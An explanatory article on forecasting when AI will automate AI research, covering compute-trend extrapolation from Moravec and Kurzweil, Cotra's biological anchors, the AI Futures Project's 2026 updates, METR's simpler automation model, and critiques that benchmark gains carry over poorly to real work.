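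Trammell adds a ceiling on how much research can usefully happen at once. Better tools, such as software that coordinates teams of agents, raise that ceiling. If it rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual results hold. If it rises more slowly, an explosion comes later. If it rises only just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation makes progress faster but steady. Nobody has measured how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same task, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and recording when more agents stop helping.

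Ord studies how long it takes to get from one AI system to its successor. In many models, capability becomes infinite by a fixed date, but Ord shows that this can't happen unless the time between systems shrinks toward zero. Large training runs currently take three months or more, though developers could also improve a finished model repeatedly instead of training a new one each time. Growth could still be extremely fast if each cycle took three months, since a tenfold improvement per cycle would amount to a 10,000-fold improvement in a year.

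## When will machines surpass humans at designing the algorithms they run?

Most recent forecasts that use explicit models expect AI to replace human AI researchers between 2027 and the early 2030s. But the forecasters don't all mean the same event, and the earliest dates rely heavily on METR's report about Anthropic, and the report's main evidence is secret. Machines have already surpassed people at designing algorithms for a few precisely stated problems, such as matrix multiplication. The oldest way to forecast when AI will replace human researchers starts from the amount of computing the job would need.

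### From a compute trend to a date

A forecaster chooses a requirement, divides it by the computing available today, and calculates how long the growth trend needs to close the gap:

years = ln(gap) / ln(yearly growth)

Suppose that training a machine that could replace AI researchers takes 1,000 times the compute of today's largest training runs. If physical compute grows fourfold a year, training runs will reach that size in ln 1,000 / ln 4 ≈ 5.0 years. If algorithmic efficiency also triples every year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year and the wait falls to 2.8 years.

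| Yearly growth | Gap of 1,000 times | Gap of 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1.49 times (better chips, fixed budget) | 17.3 years | 23.1 years |
| 4 times (physical compute) | 5.0 years | 6.6 years |
| 12 times (with better algorithms) | 2.8 years | 3.7 years |

If the estimate of the computing required is ten times too low, the forecast date is too early by only 11 months at the fastest growth rate, but by almost six years on a fixed budget. Forecasters could therefore guess the requirement very roughly and still hope for a useful date. An error in the growth rate changes the date more, because it applies to every year of the wait.

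### Computers as powerful as a brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain as the requirement. In the early 1970s, Moravec's mainframe was far too slow for even simple stereo vision in real time. Moravec estimated the number of switching operations in the brain and arrived at about 10^12 operations per second, a million times what AI researchers' computers could do. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, describes how the figures changed over the next three decades:

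| Forecast from | Operations per second | Hardware | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked microprocessors, with an effort like the Apollo program | Mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | Late 1990s |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

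The last figure, 10^14 operations per second, is extrapolated from the retina. Moravec's 1998 book explains that programs need a billion operations per second to detect edges and motion about as well as the retina does, and that the whole brain is 100,000 times larger. This forecast required a dollar to buy 100 times as much computing as the mid-1980s forecast did, but the date hardly moved because computing prices had begun to fall faster.

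The first two dates were missed because nobody paid for such a project. The price trend was more accurate. In 2015 Katja Grace found hardware prices fairly consistent with Moravec's graph, on which $1,000 bought 2.3 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Moravec's requirement is 100 million MIPS, 43 times as much. If performance per dollar improves by 32% a year, as it has for AI chips since the early 2010s, $1,000 will buy that much around 2029. Grace's own price estimate was about three times higher than the graph's, which would add four years.

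Ray Kurzweil made the method famous. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* put the requirement at 10^16 operations per second, predicted that a $1,000 computer would reach it in the early 2020s, and dated human-level AI to 2029. The price forecast was too optimistic. An H100 chip performs about a tenth as many operations per second and costs far more than $1,000.

### Hardware without the algorithm

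A computer as powerful as a brain still needs a program. John McCarthy, who helped found AI and was Moravec's adviser, thought that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs.

Later events support half of this objection. In 2004 Virginia Tech built a machine from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars. It exceeded 10^13 operations per second, Moravec's earlier figure for a whole brain, but had no program that could make it think. At Moravec's later figure of 10^14 operations per second, a brain performs about 10^23 operations in thirty years. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took three times as many, and GPT-3 was far less capable than an adult.

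Moravec replied in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that better hardware leads to better programs, and that AI tends to improve as fast as researchers get faster machines. He had earlier seen the growing computer as a platform for evolving the algorithms, while Kurzweil expected them to come from scans of the brain. Researchers instead found them mostly by experiment, and some of the best, such as the transformer, showed their full advantage only in large models. So McCarthy was probably wrong that 1970s computers were enough. But having the hardware doesn't determine when researchers will find the algorithm, and a much better algorithm could also reduce the hardware needed and make the date earlier.

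### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published the most elaborate forecast of this kind. It used several "biological anchors", or guesses about the compute needed to train a transformative AI. One anchor assumed a network that computes about as much as a brain and has to learn tasks lasting seconds, hours or years. Another was the total computation by all animal brains over the course of evolution, about 10^45 FLOP.

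The evolution anchor directly answers McCarthy's objection, since a computer that could repeat evolution wouldn't need anyone to supply the algorithm. But repeating evolution needs far more computation than any current training run. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, training compute would take 30 years to reach the anchor if it grew fourfold each year, and growth that fast probably can't last even five years.

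Cotra combined the anchors in a weighted average and got a median date in the early 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* examines why that now looks about twenty years too late. The weights mattered little because the extreme anchors roughly cancelled out. Cotra was close on spending and the price of chips. The big mistake was assuming that algorithmic efficiency would improve by 30% a year, when later estimates put the rate at about 200%.

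Cotra based the 30% mainly on Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet comparison, which implied 68% a year. She lowered that rate because she expected progress to be faster on a narrow, well-defined benchmark than toward a general system. But matching AlexNet had become easy, with little left to improve, while methods for the largest models still had a lot of room for improvement. Cotra had warned that this part of the forecast had received the least research.

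Correcting the error and accounting for longer training runs raises the growth in effective compute from 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold a year. For a trillion-fold gap, roughly what the anchors implied, the formula gives 22 years at the lower rate and 12 at the higher, or about 2042 and 2032. Cotra's own date is later because growth slows in the full model. Tom Davidson's 2023 version added AI's help with research and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's model in 2025, the answer became 2030.

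This is a good result for the method, but it isn't yet a successful prediction, because no one has built the machine whose computing requirement Cotra was estimating. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that estimating this requirement was the hard part of the problem and Cotra got it seriously wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected from the start that a new kind of AI method could make the calculation irrelevant. No such method has appeared so far, but Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late.

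Cotra has repeatedly moved the date earlier. By 2022, Cotra's median was 2040. In March 2026, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that forecasts about software engineering from two months before were much too conservative.

### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project mostly replaced the biological anchors with measurements of how much AI helps its own developers. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over coding and then research, and becoming superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%.

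One of the group's milestones is the Automated Coder, which exists once the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, dates it with a simple calculation. Its inputs are Daniel Kokotajlo's median guesses:

- AI now makes software engineers at AI companies 2 times as fast.
- The gain, which is the speedup minus 1, doubles every 5 months.
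- An Automated Coder corresponds to a speedup of 20 times.

The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Kokotajlo treats a present speedup of 1.04, a gain of 0.04, as roughly the lowest plausible value. Starting there, the gain needs 8.9 doublings and the date moves to spring 2030. If the doubling time is right, even a large disagreement about how useful AI is today changes the date by only two years.

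In November the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. All the authors now expect it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027.

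METR's assessment of Anthropic was the main reason. Lifland and colleagues estimate from it that AI alone has raised the pace of progress about 1.7 times. They then used several methods to turn this and other evidence into dates:

| Method | Date of the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
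| Extend the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in productivity per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model and keep the simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them depend on data from one company, and two can use its staff's unreliable answers about their own productivity. The earliest date also depends on treating METR's central estimate as exact. Before the report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November. The model may therefore be wrong, but the measurement may also be too high. METR considers a total speedup of 1.3 possible, and if AI accounted for 80%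 of that increase, as METR guesses, the speedup from AI alone would be only about 1.24. When the group also required its simulations to match a slower pace in May 2026, the date moved later.

Other forecasters responded more cautiously. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Cotra said some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but asked for far more and better evidence.

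### METR's simpler model

The full AI Futures model has 33 parameters, and in an earlier version one of them, which describes whether the trend in task length speeds up, could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Thomas Kwa therefore built a version with eight. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecasts the share of AI research tasks, f, that AI can do. In the model, the odds f/(1 − f) rise as a power of effective compute:

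f / (1 − f) = (effective compute / E)^v

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how fast automation increases as models improve. Kwa assumes, based on educated guesses, that f was between 25 and 50% in January 2026 and that 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2.

We can approximate the forecast by hand. If automation starts at 37.5%, the odds are 0.375/0.625, or 0.6. At 99% automation the odds are 99, or 165 times as high, so effective compute must grow by a factor of 165^(1/v). In Kwa's forecast, algorithmic efficiency initially grows fivefold a year and compute grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute initially grows 13-fold a year.

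| 1/v | Growth in effective compute needed | Date at constant growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2,100 times | End of 2028 |
| 2.85 (midpoint) | 2 million times | Autumn 2031 |
| 4.2 | 2 billion times | Spring 2034 |

The full model's median date is 2032. It assumes that automation speeds up research, ideas get harder to find, and compute grows more slowly after 2029. Kwa deliberately made some assumptions conservative. In the model, AI never does 100% of the work and can't compensate for the tasks it is unable to do, so at 99% automation the people doing the last 1% still limit the speed of research. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people slow it down.

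Kwa spent only about 15 hours on the model and doesn't put much weight on its exact dates. The model also can't be checked against earlier years, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. It is older than METR's report on Anthropic, so its later date of 2032 doesn't mean that METR still expects that date after examining the new evidence.

### Targets, remarks and surveys

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company may miss this goal. Such a target shows what a company is working toward, and perhaps what it considers feasible, but not how likely it is to succeed.

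Anthropic has predicted that powerful AI, meaning systems more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, will exist by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written before this year's acceleration, put the chance of that at about 6%.

Pachocki says a wave of pretraining advances could come "as soon as 2027". OpenAI distinguishes this narrower possibility from full automation, in which AI would run the whole development process without people. He argues by analogy with mathematics, where OpenAI had given its models open problems for more than a year before one base model improved enough to solve many of them in quick succession. Deep learning could have a similar moment, since researchers have often missed simple ideas for years. Pachocki concedes that the field depends more on experiments than mathematics does, and says only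 that such a wave is conceivable.

Pachocki's event is the closest of these to algorithm design. AI could find better training methods than people do while people still chose the goals, ran the company and checked the results. AI could also do this without any change in the share of tasks it performs, which is what Kwa's model measures.

Survey forecasts can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For the full automation of every occupation, the forecast did not reach 50% until 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same abilities, and *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) attributes the gap of about seventy years to the framing. The survey also predates reasoning models, coding agents and the mathematical results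 of 2026, so it is a poor guide to what researchers would answer now.

### Does benchmark progress carry over to real work?

Ramez Naam, a technologist and author, thinks the early dates rely on the wrong data. His *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) compares benchmark trends with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The comparison uses AI's 80% time horizon, the length of task it can complete with an 80% success rate.

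On real work, that length was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from the capabilities index to METR's benchmark gives roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long. The original *AI 2027* scenario was off by more than a factor of 100. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, so the gap is widening.

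The likely cause is that benchmarks need tasks with clear instructions and answers that a program can check, whereas real research is messier. METR has found the same problem in its own work. It reported in March 2026 that about half of the code changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests would not have satisfied the projects' maintainers.

Part of the gap arises because METR times its tasks by how long a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist who knows the project can be up to ten times faster. Dividing OpenAI's factor of 33 by ten leaves about three, though ten is the upper end of the estimate.

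The 80% threshold also makes the agents look worse than a lower one would. OpenAI reports a success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours. If failures came at a constant rate per minute of work, an agent that completed 80% of 16-minute tasks would complete only 8% of three-hour tasks. Many failures must therefore have causes largely unrelated to length, such as vague instructions or missing context. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and broken tools, but the adjustment is uncertain, and a small error in it can greatly change the task length at which agents reach 80%. At a 50% threshold, OpenAI's agents would handle tasks of roughly two hours.

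How much the gap delays the forecasts depends on whether it is growing. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, and by Naam's rule of thumb, each doubling takes about five points on the capabilities index. At the 15 points a year that the AI Futures Project assumed in August, those 25 points would take about 20 months, so real work would lag behind the benchmarks by that long. A constant lag of that size would move a forecast of 2027 to 2029. A growing lag could move it much further, but four months of data from one company are weak evidence of a trend, and success on the longer tasks doubled between March and October.

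The criticism applies more to the original *AI 2027* scenario than to the November forecast, which mostly uses productivity and the pace of progress instead of task length. It still matters for the November forecast because METR measured the pace with an index of well-specified tests. If gains on such tests carry over poorly to research, the pace on the index may double while the pace of building better models rises much less.

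Forecasters also disagree about how long the benchmark trend will last. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, calculates that the length of tasks AI can complete was growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It expects a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing and can no longer grow so fast. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* warns that it is hard to predict when such slowdowns will come. Early in 2026, a team at the Wharton business school fitted curves to METR's data and predicted that growth would soon level off, but the next AI model scored well above their curve.

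### What the forecasters disagree about

Growth in compute mainly affects forecasts for later dates. If physical compute grew 1.49-fold a year instead of fourfold, while algorithmic efficiency kept tripling, a thousandfold gap would take 4.6 years to close instead of 2.8. The slowdown would hardly affect a forecast for 2027, because most of the chips for that year are already in operation or on order. Compute also matters for explaining the recent acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to account for much of it. If they are right, progress should slow when spending levels off, and extending the 2026 trend gives dates that are too early.

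**The returns to research** determine how fast progress goes once AI does much of the work. In Kwa's model, the date depends most on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how easily better models turn into more automation. Steeply diminishing returns alone move the median only to 2034, and moving it past 2036 requires slow automation too. With the model's middle values, 100 times the research labor multiplies research output by only about 2.6, compared with 12.6 in Greenblatt's formula. This difference is part of the dispute over whether chips would hold back automated researchers. It has little effect on when AI reaches 99% automation, but a much larger effect on how quickly AI improves after that.

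**The definition of "surpass"** accounts for much of the remaining spread. A spring 2026 forum post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, had a median of early 2031 for parity in AI research, according to *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, an online summary. At parity, a company would lose as much by going back to the AI of 2020 as by firing all its human researchers. The events behind the other dates are quite different:

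| Event | Forecast or target |
|---|---|
| A wave of AI-made advances in pretraining | Conceivable as soon as 2027 (Pachocki) |
| AI researchers alone beat the best human team without AI | 2027 (Lifland and colleagues) |
| AI can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 (Lifland and colleagues) |
| An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (OpenAI's target) |
| AI does 99% of AI research tasks | 2032 (METR's simpler model) |
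| Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 (AI Impacts' 2023 survey) |

To reach the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone, an AI has to outperform people working without AI, but no one at these companies works that way anymore. A company could pass the milestone and still get better results from people and AI together, so it would have good reason to keep its researchers. In Kwa's model, people also still do some of the work at 99% automation, and that last 1% limits how fast the rest can go.
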